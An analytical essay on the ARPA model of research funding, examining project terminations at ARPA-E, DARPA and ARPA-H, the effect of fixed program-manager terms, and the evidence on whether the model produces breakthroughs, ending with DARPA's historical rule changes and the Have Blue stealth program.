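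A red rating was the best sign that a project would end early. Of the 25 projects that did, all but three were red in their final quarter, and missed milestones were the most common reason for ending them. But only between one in eight and one in four of the projects that were ever red ended early while red. A third of red ratings improved by the next quarter. ARPA-E has no rule that a project must end after two red quarters in a row, and some projects with several in a row recovered and finished.

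The National Academies defend this discretion by arguing that an automatic rule could end a good project because its lead scientist fell ill. That is a fair point, but an agency could have a rule with exceptions. Without any rule, outsiders have a harder time telling whether an official is being patient with a difficult project or is unwilling to admit that it has failed.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) treats these powers as real options, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to change an investment once more information comes in. Because an ARPA-E program director can abandon, contract or expand a project, they can start riskier projects than an official who must fund the whole term. Goldstein and Kearney found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and were more likely to alter a struggling project than to give a successful one a larger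 budget or more time.

In the same study, projects that had shrunk were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of the same final size. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would be less likely to produce them than one planned at $2 million.

One explanation is that officials cut the right projects, which were already doing badly. The cut itself may also have done some of the damage, because the teams had hired people and bought equipment for a larger job. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their data support the claim that officials respond to bad news, but the benefit of that response is harder to judge because ARPA-E has no comparable group of projects that it left alone.

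ARPA-E's reviews stop far less than the gate in the example. The unreliable gate would stop more than seven approaches in ten. A gate that stopped only 5.7%, ARPA-E's lower figure, would save roughly $17 million of the $300 million that phase two costs.

But the comparison is not entirely fair. ARPA-E had already rejected about 95% of applicants, so its projects may have had much better odds than one in ten. Its projects were also small, so stopping a typical one with six months left would save perhaps half a million dollars. A program director might reasonably prefer to let the team finish and write up what it learned. The case for stopping is much stronger just before a phase that costs six times as much as the one before it.

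Officials may also be right to tolerate failure. The National Academies cite Gustavo Manso (2011), who argued that strict termination rules and short-term pay for performance suit research that improves a known technology. People who explore something new tend to fail early and often, so they need more time and tolerance. If Manso is right, an ARPA agency that stopped every project at its first missed milestone would teach performers to propose only milestones they were sure to meet.

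### The missing figures at DARPA and ARPA-H

Neither DARPA nor ARPA-H appears to publish figures like ARPA-E's. DARPA's failures are known mostly through individual stories. The Congressional Research Service mentions a "mechanical elephant" for carrying loads through the jungles of Vietnam, which the agency's director Eberhardt Rechtin called a "damn fool" project and ended before Congress could look into it. It also describes an experimental hypersonic aircraft that broke up nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight in 2011, the year the program ended. These cases show that DARPA stops some projects, but they can't be used to calculate how often.

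DARPA may not have had the records to calculate how often go/no-go decisions stopped work. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a 2001 study for the agency, could not establish how many programs DARPA had managed during the 1990s. High turnover among program managers left the agency with a poor memory of its successes and failures, and it did not keep good records to compensate. The study also suggested that DARPA had a motive for not counting, because Congress had misread such numbers in the past and often expected more than the agency's history could justify.

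Even careful records could understate how often reviews end a team's funding if they counted only formal terminations. When DARPA declines to buy the next phase of a contract, the team loses its funding but is recorded as having completed its work. A useful count would include every team that reached a review and did not get the next phase, and would separate teams that failed from those that did well but lost to a better rival.

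ARPA-H has less excuse for the lack of figures, because the law requires its director to report each year, as part of the budget request, which projects the agency terminated in the previous fiscal year and why. The budget document for fiscal year 2027 lists no terminated projects, even though the director writes in its opening letter that the agency ends failing projects quickly. None of the document's performance measures tracks missed milestones or projects that ended early.

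The list of projects that ARPA-H gave up on may exist in a separate report. The law requires ARPA-H to send that report to four congressional committees but does not require anyone to publish it. The same law does require publication of each program's goals and milestones, and of a future evaluation by the National Academies.

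## Why must program managers leave after a few years?

DARPA prints the date a program manager's appointment ends on their ID badge, usually four or five years after they arrived. In an essay on its own culture, DARPA (2016) called this turnover probably its most distinctive feature and the most important reason it keeps innovating. Most of the support for that claim comes from managers and office directors describing their own workplace. Outside research provides some evidence of where knowledge goes when managers leave, but much less about whether the deadline makes them better at the job.

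### How long they can stay

The U.S. Code limits ARPA-H program managers to six years. The director appoints them for three years and may reappoint them once. The director's own term is four years, also renewable once, although the Trump administration removed the first director early.

DARPA's limit is looser. Its managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. A special hiring power makes this possible, according to *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024). Congress lets the agency hire scientists and engineers directly from industry and universities for fixed terms, usually three to five years, so it can hire quickly without offering permanent jobs. ARPA-H's director has a similar power and can pay scientific staff as much as the President earns. The law also bars ARPA-H, with some exceptions, from hiring anyone who has worked for NIH in the past three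 years, so its managers are nearly always newcomers.

These terms fit awkwardly with the length of programs. ARPA-H tells candidates that most programs last three to five years, and a manager needs time to design one first. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, 2015) found that DARPA managers often spend a year or more studying a field before they write a plan. If a manager at ARPA-H took a year to design a five-year program like PRINT and left after one term, the heart teams would just be reaching the test for a beating heart, with three years to go before the final results in pigs. A manager who served both terms could see the program through, but only by starting it almost immediately.

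### What the deadline is supposed to do

The first argument for fixed terms is that they create urgency. A manager with a four-year term who puts off a difficult idea until next year loses a quarter of the time available, while a permanent official loses very little. Mike Walker, a DARPA program manager, called the sense of time running out "the heart of the whole thing", because it pushes people to build a prototype before they feel ready.

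In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programs at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, describes the same pressure. He says managers start thinking about their next program as soon as they sell one, because they have only four to six years. One of his mistakes, he says, was spreading himself too thin. A manager with eight programs and fourteen handovers to users starts to miss things, even with good support staff. He also took longer than he would have liked to learn how to manage people, a skill DARPA didn't look for when it hired academics. In a permanent job, he could have kept using what he had learned.

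Turnover is also meant to bring in new ideas. One DARPA office director put it at 25% a year, which would mean about 25 new people among nearly 100 managers, most of whom arrive with a program they want to run. DARPA also argues that forgetting can be useful, because long-serving employees sometimes cite an old failure as proof that something can't work, even after the technology has changed. The agency's example is stealth. Armed forces had long wanted aircraft that radar couldn't detect before new radar-absorbing materials, and computers that could keep an unstable aircraft level, made them practical.

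Stealth shows that an idea that once failed can become feasible. It would be better evidence for turnover if a veteran had blocked the idea and a newcomer had revived it, but DARPA doesn't say this happened. Yerger points out that some old ideas still won't work, and taxpayers pay for each new manager to find that out. An agency could get much of the benefit of turnover without forgetting past work if it recorded why each idea failed and checked from time to time whether the reason still held.

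A program manager can also throw out an old approach without waiting for a successor to do it. Elliott had spent $10–12 million over four years on software that extracted causes and effects from text using older language-processing methods. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of what his teams had built with a fine-tuned language model, which worked as well on the first attempt and in some cases much better. Elliott calls this a technical failure because he hadn't foreseen how fast the field would move. He lists it with other ways a manager can fail, such as asking the wrong question or starting at the wrong time.

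The third argument is that a manager who must leave has less reason to build an empire. In many bureaucracies, officials gain status by adding subordinates. A term-limited manager would soon have to give up any department he built, and good work won't win him a promotion within the agency. ARPA-H asks for candidates who want to make something and hand it off "rather than build an empire".

DARPA has stayed small, which fits this argument, but it also has no laboratories to staff. The law caps ARPA-H's staff at 210 unless the director notifies Congress that the agency needs more. It is hard to tell how much the fixed terms add to these other limits. They certainly don't prevent every kind of bureaucracy, because they don't apply to rules. Elliott says that people at DARPA keep adding rules and procedures until some contradict each other, and that decades may pass before somebody clears them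 out.

The fourth argument is that short terms make managers more willing to take risks. Justin Sanchez, who ran DARPA's biology office, said that people who can only lose their jobs by messing up "do just enough not to mess up". DARPA's managers are leaving anyway, so they have less to lose if a program fails. DARPA named Chris Schulz its Program Manager of the Year for 2011, even though both test flights of his hypersonic aircraft had ended early. The award shows that DARPA tolerates failure, but an agency with permanent staff could give the same award.

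Piore and colleagues report that about half of the National Science Foundation's program managers are on contracts of one to three years, shorter than DARPA's. Yet the MIT professors they interviewed considered the foundation very cautious, and some said they had to do much of the research before they could win a grant for it. So short terms alone can't make an agency bold. The foundation's managers come from the disciplines they fund and have much less say than DARPA's over what to fund. If fixed terms do encourage risk-taking, they probably do so only when managers are also free to take risks.

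A deadline could even make managers more cautious. Someone who will be looking for a job in four years has a reason to prefer results that a future employer can see by then. Yerger warns that close tracking of progress can favour near-term results, and this effect would be stronger for a manager with little time left. One could check whether managers start safer projects towards the end of their terms.

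### When the champion leaves

John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's information office, said, "Nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it." If he is right, a program is at some risk when its manager leaves. Fisher left HACMS halfway through, and its software still withstood the hackers three years later. But a successor may have little interest in an inherited program and may want its money for something else.

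DARPA presents turnover as an advantage because new managers have no loyalty to the ideas or performers they inherit, so they feel free to cut whatever isn't working. This is useful in an agency where officials rarely end projects early, as at ARPA-E. But a newcomer can also end a promising project because nobody is left to explain why it deserves more time, and outsiders would not be able to tell that decision from one to cut a failing project.

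Managers' departures especially threaten the handover to users. DARPA gives its managers the main responsibility for this work, but program manager Matt Hepburn said that it may take five or ten years, which is longer than most of them stay. Elliott says it takes someone willing to knock on "a thousand doors" in the bureaucracy, which is a different skill from inventing a program. When DARPA wrote its essay, it had an office that helped managers with the handover throughout their programs, so some of the contacts could remain after a manager left.

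DARPA can pursue a problem that takes decades through a series of programs, but it says that work its offices would like to support doesn't happen unless they find a manager who is committed to it. If each manager stays four or five years, a twenty-year problem needs four or five people in a row who want to work on it, and a single gap between them could scatter the teams.

Program managers' short terms also affect researchers who want funding. In *DARPA DSO director pitch us problems not solutions* (Boyd, 2017), William Regli of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office advised them to find the newest managers, who are the most interested in new partnerships and are often still shaping their programs. A researcher who has spent years getting to know one manager may have to start again with a new one.

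### Where the knowledge goes

Consultants hold much of DARPA's institutional knowledge. Piore and colleagues found that outside consulting firms train new program managers and advise them throughout their terms, often with the same individuals assigned to the agency for years. Some of these consultants are former program managers or performers. Most organisations keep a permanent core and use temporary workers to absorb changes in demand, whereas DARPA has temporary officials at the centre and long-serving contractors around them.

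Piore and colleagues conclude that much of the agency's flexibility is "illusory". That seems a little strong, because the managers still choose the programs and the teams. But their conclusion does weaken the case for turnover as a source of fresh thinking, since newcomers learn the job from people who have been around much longer. The term limits also don't apply to the consulting firms, which have a commercial interest in larger contracts.

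The scientific knowledge mostly stays with the researchers. In a 2010 paper, reprinted in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019), Erica Fuchs studied how managers spread it. She did about fifty interviews about four semiconductor technologies that DARPA's microsystems office had supported between 1992 and 2008, and checked them against archives and the researchers' publications and patents.

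One program manager described how he had started work on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the company Amberwave, had shown him that it was possible. Jason Woo of UCLA then brought him a graph with two data points, showing how the material's electrical properties changed as the share of germanium rose. The manager told Woo that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. He sent Woo a little money and gave about $2 million to Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who had been looking at the same effect.

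Fitzgerald and Meyerson had never published or patented anything together, and leading scientists tend to guard their early results. But DARPA required the teams it funded to present their work to each other at workshops, so each learned some of what the other was doing. DARPA's support also persuaded IBM to spend its own money. Silicon-germanium eventually went into mainstream chip production.

In Fuchs's account, a manager introduces researchers to one another, asks them what might be possible, picks out themes that several are working on separately, and pays them to go further, sometimes in competition. After Tony Tether became director in 2001, established companies led many of the teams, and universities and start-ups often had to join them as junior partners. Managers worked with these new teams in much the same way as before, despite the change of director and considerable turnover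 among the managers themselves.

Knowledge can survive a manager's departure. Fitzgerald, Woo and Meyerson still knew what they had learned, and so did everyone who had heard them speak. But an overview of everyone's work is easier to lose. Fuchs suggests that, early on, the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. If he had left before the workshops, perhaps nobody else would have connected their work.

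Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, looked for the effect of this networking in the records of MIT's licensing office, where researchers report inventions they might patent. He also interviewed 39 DARPA-funded scientists and program managers. He matched DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that had other funding, and found that the DARPA-funded research was at least 6.0 percentage points more likely to involve a novel collaboration.

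Colatat's study is better evidence than a former manager's memories, though it comes from one university and covers only work that led to a reported invention. DARPA may also pick subjects that need unfamiliar partners, and matching can't remove every such difference. Colatat attributes the result to the way DARPA's managers develop programs and work with researchers. Neither he nor Fuchs compared managers on fixed terms with permanent ones. A manager who stayed for twenty years could hold the same workshops and would know more people to invite, though he might keep inviting the people he already knew best.

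DARPA refused to give Piore and colleagues the data they needed to list its projects and trace the people involved. With that data, they could have run a direct test by comparing programs that lost their manager midway with programs that didn't. Researchers have documented the turnover, the role of the consultants and the new collaborations, but the claims that a deadline makes managers work faster and take more risks still rest on accounts from people who worked under one.

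### Finding enough replacements

Fixed terms also commit an agency to constant recruiting, and ARPA-H has struggled with this. It had 15 program managers in July 2024, according to *Biomedical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By fiscal year 2025 it had 27, about half its target of 50. The agency had planned to employ 205 people by the end of fiscal year 2026, but its budget for that year shows the equivalent of 132 full-time staff.

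ARPA-H officials told GAO auditors that they were competing with higher private-sector salaries and that few people from diverse backgrounds had the specialised skills they needed. The agency made most of its scientific hires through an expedited process and gave ten of them a pay incentive, according to Government Executive (2025). But it had no long-term workforce plan and had not checked whether the incentives helped. The auditors recommended that ARPA-H make such a plan, study its recruitment data and study its pay data. ARPA-H accepted all three recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open.

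Money is only part of the problem, because ARPA-H also asks people to leave a career for a job that will end in three to six years. They must be US citizens with an advanced technical degree and experience in health or biology, and be willing to come to Washington at least twice a month. In return they control a research budget that few universities could offer, which is enough for some people.

If ARPA-H reached 50 managers, it would need about 17 replacements a year if everyone left after one three-year term, or about eight if everyone stayed for six years. The first terms of the 15 managers employed in July 2024 will all end by July 2027, and a hiring freeze like the one in 2025 does not extend anyone's term. The agency has 27 managers for more than two dozen programs, so it has few people to spare when someone leaves.

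When terms come up for renewal, ARPA-H's director can keep the best managers and let the others go. Stefanie Tompkins, then head of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, said that about 30% of new managers turn out to be "amazing", but nobody can tell in advance which ones. After three years the director should have a good idea. But a director who is 23 managers short has a strong reason to renew almost everyone, which in practice makes the three-year term a six-year one.

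## What evidence is there that the model works?

ARPA-E's projects have produced more patents per dollar than research at two other Energy Department offices, and the riskier projects its managers chose do not seem to have done much worse than the safer ones. But nobody has shown that the model produces more breakthroughs than other ways of funding research. The main studies cover only ARPA-E, mostly in its first six years. Some evidence from biology also suggests that very good scientists do better when funders leave them alone.

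### Why success is hard to measure

Most research projects lead to little, but one great success can justify many failures, so an agency's record depends on a few rare events. Suppose one project in a thousand transforms an industry. At that rate, ARPA-E's first 471 projects would have had a 62% chance of producing no such success. If its managers had been twice as good at picking projects, the chance would still have been 39%. Nobody could therefore tell from six years without a breakthrough whether the agency was very good or mediocre.

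Successes also take a long time to become visible. As an example, the National Academies compare how much information different technologies could store per dollar. Around 1970, magnetic disks seemed about to overtake printed paper, but they improved only modestly over the next 15 years. Magnetic tape had improved slowly since 1950 and seemed to have levelled off. Both had beaten paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development, while punch cards never did. A funder who reviewed disks and tape in 1985 might reasonably have given up on both.

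There is no control group. ARPA agencies choose their teams carefully, so if the teams do well, the reason could be the money, the close management or that they were already good.

Most of the numbers come from ARPA-E because it let researchers analyse its records. DARPA would be the natural place to look for rare and slow successes, since it is nearly seventy years old, but Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, it had opened its internal archives to only two academic researchers. Those two, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, wrote a history of DARPA's 1980s work on machine intelligence.

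As DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar told the National Academies that an agency pursuing transformational innovation has "no viable metrics for judging success." She was probably right about periods of five or six years, though the view also suited her because she had a budget to defend.

### Do managers choose well?

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the choices ARPA-E's program directors made with those that reviewers' scores alone would have produced. This comparison is possible because the directors see the scores but don't have to follow them.

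One study collected the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. For each program, it calculated the cutoff score a proposal would have needed under a strict ranking. BEEST, a program on car batteries, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. Of the 165 completed projects in the study, 55% had scored below their program's cutoff. That share would have been closer to 69% if the program directors had ignored the scores, so the directors gave the reviewers some weight but often overruled them.

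Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, and a low score from another did little harm. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 would have had better odds than one with three 3s. When Goldstein and Kearney looked only at proposals with at least three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of one enthusiastic reviewer was larger. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative". That result is less certain, because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of fifteen that Goldstein and Kearney tested.

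The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial progress such as private investment. But projects whose lowest reviewer score fell below the threshold for that measure were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the harshest reviewer may sometimes have been right.

However, 165 projects are too few to rule out a large difference. Projects with a low average score were 2.6 percentage points more likely to produce a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points. The directors' boldness could have substantially worsened results without the study detecting it. It could also have had benefits that the study missed, because unusual research tends to take longer to gain recognition and the oldest projects had started only six years earlier.

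A bigger gap in the study is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have done. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the directors' bold choices with their safe ones, but not with the projects a panel would have funded instead. Still, if the scores predicted success and the directors had no special insight, the low-scoring projects they funded should have done worse. They apparently didn't, so either the scores predicted little or the directors were good at finding the exceptions. Both possibilities weaken the case for funding proposals strictly by score.

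Research on other funders also suggests that panels put novel work at a disadvantage. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews this research, including a study of ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, novel proposals were 7–9% less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same score. The disadvantage seems to come from having to agree as a group, which an ARPA manager doesn't have to do.

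But officials who are free to fund risky research do not always do so. Between 1990 and 2006, the National Science Foundation had a scheme that let its program directors fund high-risk research without outside review. The scheme was very successful at producing transformative science, according to an evaluation that Franzoni and Veugelers cite, yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money they could have used. ARPA-E's directors were more willing to use their freedom, possibly because of their fixed terms, the agency's culture or the kind of person it hires. The study of proposals can't separate these explanations.

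### Does the research produce more?

For the 2017 assessment of ARPA-E, Goldstein compared its awards with those of two other parts of the Energy Department: the Office of Science, which mainly funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
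| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded per patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

ARPA-E's lead over the Office of Science in publications disappeared once Goldstein allowed for its larger and longer awards. Its lead in patents over EERE is more impressive, because EERE also funds practical technology, yet its awardees had only a third of the odds of getting a patent that ARPA-E's had. But the offices have different jobs, and an agency that looks for new inventions will get more patents than one that helps to improve and deploy existing products. People can also inflate their patent counts. Norm Augustine, who chaired the report that called for ARPA-E's creation, said that in some places people get four or five patents where one would do, because it impresses their boss or funder.

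A later study by Goldstein and several colleagues, published in *Nature Energy* in September 2020, looked at whether the inventions led to successful companies. It compared 25 start-ups from ARPA-E's first group of awardees with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age. After their awards, the ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of the others. But they did no better at surviving, raising venture capital, being acquired or going public than companies with EERE grants or companies that had never applied to ARPA-E. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes the results and the argument that followed.

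The ARPA-E companies did better than those ARPA-E rejected. The award may have helped them, or ARPA-E may have turned away the weaker companies. With only 25 start-ups, the study could also have missed a real difference in rare events such as stock market listings.

ARPA-E replied that the study had left out companies that grew out of university research. One of these, the battery company QuantumScape, came from a Stanford project and was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first program directors, calculated that such spin-offs, together with some investment the study had missed, would nearly double the $984 million of venture capital it had counted. Goldstein answered that she had included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, to keep the groups comparable. Her rule makes the comparison fairer but also excludes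 some of the rare, large successes that an ARPA agency is meant to find.

Danielson preferred to judge ARPA-E by those successes. He counted three companies with a combined value of $8.5 billion, compared that with ARPA-E's total funding of $3.3 billion, and likened the result to a 19% annual return for taxpayers. This calculation is very generous because it credits ARPA-E with the companies' entire value, although private investors also paid to build them and most of the value belongs to shareholders. Danielson's firm had invested in ten ARPA-E start-ups, including QuantumScape.

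Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, defended the agency differently. He told Physics Today that its job is to research technologies that could become the basis of new industries, not to create businesses, and that even the best technology then has to struggle for private money. This defense fits the study's findings of many patents but ordinary business outcomes. It also makes the agency hard to fault, because the agency's supporters can blame the market whenever a technology fails to reach it.

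In 2017, a National Academies committee saw clear signs of progress and wrote that the agency "is not failing and is not in need of reform". By then, 45 projects had attracted more than $1.25 billion of private money, and 36 had led to new companies. The committee also said that nobody could yet tell whether any of the technologies would transform the energy industry, and that this might take a decade or more.

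The committee's finding that ARPA-E was "not failing" is modest by its own reasoning. It argued that a research agency this young can be judged firmly only in extreme cases, such as when it is doing very badly. ARPA-E was not doing very badly, but its performance could still have been anywhere from fairly ordinary to excellent. The committee also looked for lasting communities of researchers, which supporters often list among the model's benefits, but found little evidence that such a community would survive without ARPA-E's funding.

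All this evidence comes from a small circle of people. Goldstein worked on the selection study, the start-up study and the comparison of offices. Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, and Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote the 2017 assessment. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the start-up study was not flattering. A study of another agency by a different team would add more than another analysis of the same projects.

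### The case for leaving scientists alone

The strongest evidence against close management comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research that supports "people, not projects". Its investigators choose their own questions and can change them. They don't need preliminary data to start, and the institute doesn't expect early results. Scientists with NIH grants usually have to state their aims in advance.

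In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Howard Hughes investigators with similarly qualified scientists on NIH grants. The Howard Hughes group published more high-impact papers. Their work was also more novel and produced more hits and more flops, as one would expect from people who take larger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

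The comparison can't show which part of the arrangement made the difference. As Franzoni and Veugelers point out, the institute may be good at choosing adventurous people, or the longer grants may matter more than the freedom. They also cite studies in which academics did more novel work after getting tenure, which supports the idea that security encourages exploration.

Manso's theory explains why the model might work. Suppose a scientist has four years of funding. A familiar method gives a useful result in half of all years. A new method has a one-in-four chance of working. If it works, it gives a useful result every year. If it doesn't, the scientist finds out after one year and goes back to the familiar method. The table shows the average number of results under two rules.

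| | Funding for all four years | Funding stops after a failed first year |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the familiar method | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Try the new method first | 2.125 | 1.0 |

With secure funding, the scientist should try the new method, because failure would take up only one year, while success would bring benefits in all four. If a failed first year would end the funding, the familiar method becomes the better choice, even though nobody has forbidden risky work. Manso therefore advises funders to tolerate early failure in exploratory research.

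A go/no-go decision looks very much like the rule in the second column. Azoulay and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Howard Hughes study, accept that taking freedom away from researchers might be expected to hinder exploration. But they argue that in an ARPA agency the program manager does most of the exploring, by choosing the goal and backing several ways of reaching it. A PRINT team can't retreat to a familiar method, because ARPA-H is paying it to print an organ. If the team fails, the manager can give the money to another team with a different idea. In the example, nobody else can use the money that the scientist loses.

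That answer is mostly convincing, but teams still make some choices. They decide what to propose, and within a project they can choose the route most likely to pass the next test, even if another would work better in the end. The answer also requires managers to be safe from early punishment. If the director judged managers by how many milestones their teams met each year, the managers would have the same reason to play safe as the scientist in the example.

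The Howard Hughes study also measured high-impact papers, which ARPA agencies don't mainly aim for. Such papers are a sensible measure for scientists who want to find out how cells work, but an eye transplant program that produced many of them and no working eye would have failed. The study compared Howard Hughes with NIH, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a team under an active program manager. It is most relevant to ARPA-H, which works in the same field and often depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule.

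Franzoni and Veugelers doubt that staged funding would suit most science. They say it works best when a project can start small, run quick tests or meet clear interim milestones. They consider these conditions the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment and a lot of effort. By this standard, PRINT's early tests of heart cells suit staged funding much better than THEA's slow work on nerve repair.

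ARPA-E has been closer to Manso's advice than its reputation suggests. It ended few projects early and gave many more time. The National Academies concluded that it combined exploration with the improvement of known technologies. Its results are therefore evidence that the model works when managers are fairly patient, but they can't show that stopping projects quickly makes research more productive.

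A 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt, which Franzoni and Veugelers summarise, found that NIH grants whose early results showed more risk-taking had a renewal rate 4% to 9.5% lower than others. A renewal resembles a go/no-go decision, so if ARPA's strict reviews have the same bias, they could gradually remove the risky projects that managers worked to select. Researchers could test this with ARPA-E's records by comparing how often officials cut projects that had divided the reviewers and projects that all the reviewers had liked.

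### What ARPA-H measures about itself

ARPA-H's director, Alicia Jackson, told Congress in a letter that the agency ends failing projects quickly, and added, "This discipline is the ARPA model, and it works." ARPA-H had then existed for about four years. As support, she cited more than $3 billion invested in research, over two dozen programs and hundreds of performers. These figures measure how much work the agency has started rather than the results of that work.

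ARPA-H tracks its work with two common management tools, "Objectives and Key Results" and "Key Performance Indicators". The performance figures in its budget request include how long it takes to notify Congress of a new program, how many program managers it has and how quickly it commits money. These three figures are useful for running an agency, but they don't measure whether its programs help patients.

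The scientific firsts ARPA-H reports, such as THEA's work on preserving donor eyes, are better evidence. But the agency chose which results to mention, and it can't say how far the same teams would have got with ordinary grants.

The National Academies' evaluation of ARPA-H is still to come, and its timing will matter a great deal. Results from PRINT's final tests in pigs can't arrive before the second half of 2029. Until then, evaluators would have to rely largely on papers, patents and early milestones, as they did with ARPA-E. A later evaluation could examine whether the organs work and, if ARPA-H tracks the applicants it rejected, whether any of them made working organs without its help.

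## Did DARPA's best-known successes come from bounded programs?

The four DARPA successes described below came mostly from programs with a definite goal and someone who could stop them, though some also relied on work that had neither. People who recommend the ARPA model often cite DARPA's famous results, such as the internet and stealth aircraft, as evidence for the rules it uses today. Those results support today's rules only if the people who achieved them worked under similar ones, and DARPA has tightened and loosened its rules several times.

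### How the rules changed

In 1962 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider became head of ARPA's new computing office. He wanted people to work with computers directly, and he supported research on time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine at once. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, describes how the office spent its money under Licklider and his successors. An official would call a researcher and suggest a project, and if the two agreed, approval was nearly certain before the formal proposal arrived. The office also gave large block grants to a few universities, including MIT and Stanford, whose computer scientists could spend part of the money on whatever interested them. Departments outside this group complained that the office overlooked them.

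Jack Ruina, who became ARPA's director in 1961, encouraged this style because he valued scientific merit above immediate military use. According to Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Ruina let managers commit money several years ahead and award contracts without competition.

In 1970, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a military function. This rule, the Mansfield Amendment, lasted less than a year, but managers kept justifying their work by its military uses. Larry Roberts, who then ran the computing office, said he had to produce considerable paperwork and take on more development work, but that DARPA found extra money for the applied projects and did not cut his basic research. The amendment may therefore have done less damage than its reputation suggests.

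George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, went much further, refusing to fund programs unless their managers could thoroughly answer every one of his famous questions. The ideas behind the questions were not new to DARPA. He wanted concrete deliverables and milestones, and he mocked the agency he had inherited as "NSF West", after the National Science Foundation. He was also pessimistic about artificial intelligence, a field that had developed with Licklider's kind of funding.

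Computer scientists thought Heilmeier left too little for basic research. Robert Kahn agreed to run the computing office only if DARPA spent more on it, and Heilmeier's successor, Robert Fossum, accepted the condition. By 1982 the office's budget had recovered to $82 million. As late as 2005, John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, told the New York Times that American computer science had gained more from longer-term work "than from the deliverables".

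A 1984 law on competition for government contracts also stopped DARPA managers from working out the details of a project with one researcher in advance, because that might give a bidder an unfair advantage. Awards that had once taken days or weeks increasingly took months. Paul Losleben, a program manager, recalled having twice his earlier budget and accomplishing less. The added bureaucracy slowed managers down but did not make their programs more bounded, since it gave them neither clearer goals nor firmer end dates.

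Starting in 2001, Tony Tether revived Heilmeier's emphasis on milestones. Fuchs found that performers typically had six to nine months to reach the results needed for a go/no-go review. Two of Tether's critics, the computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, said the reviews were 12 to 18 months apart.

Between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, but the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million. These figures come from *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing. DARPA gave reasons other than go/no-go reviews for the fall. Universities lost about $16 million as DARPA made more of its computer security research secret, $20 million as work on intelligent software moved beyond fundamental research, and $11 million when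 Congress ended a program, partly over privacy. Together, these changes account for about half of the fall. Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of computer networks, turned down a DARPA project because he would have had to hire only American graduate students.

Tether told the committee that DARPA's total funding for universities was steady at about $450 million a year. He complained that his critics never named the research that was not being done. This complaint was a little unfair, since nobody can list the discoveries a missing grant would have led to. Still, the critics could show only that money had moved, not that the results had suffered. Kahn, who had once held out for more basic research, now defended the changes, saying that "times have changed".

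### Four successes

Have Blue, the first stealth aircraft, was the most tightly bounded of the four, and DARPA started building it while Heilmeier was director. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta trace it to 1974, when a Pentagon official named Chuck Myers suggested a combat aircraft that Soviet air defences could hardly detect. DARPA asked aircraft companies for ideas. Most offered slight improvements, but DARPA wanted to make aircraft roughly ten times harder for radar to see. It paid several companies for studies, and Lockheed, which it had not invited, asked to join without pay. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA chose Lockheed to build a prototype in 1976, and the aircraft flew successfully the next year.

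Have Blue was very expensive by DARPA's standards, and Heilmeier would not start building until the Air Force backed it, because only the Air Force could turn a prototype into a weapon. Air Force generals were sceptical because they expected a stealthy aircraft to be slower and less manoeuvrable, but they agreed on condition that the money did not come from existing Air Force programs. After the test flights, the Pentagon ordered a stealth attack aircraft on a four-year schedule. Lockheed delivered the first F-117A in 1981, and the aircraft did very well in the 1991 Gulf War. Have Blue had all five limits. Its one weakness was that few people could have stopped it, because only a dozen or so officials in the Pentagon and the Air Force knew about it.

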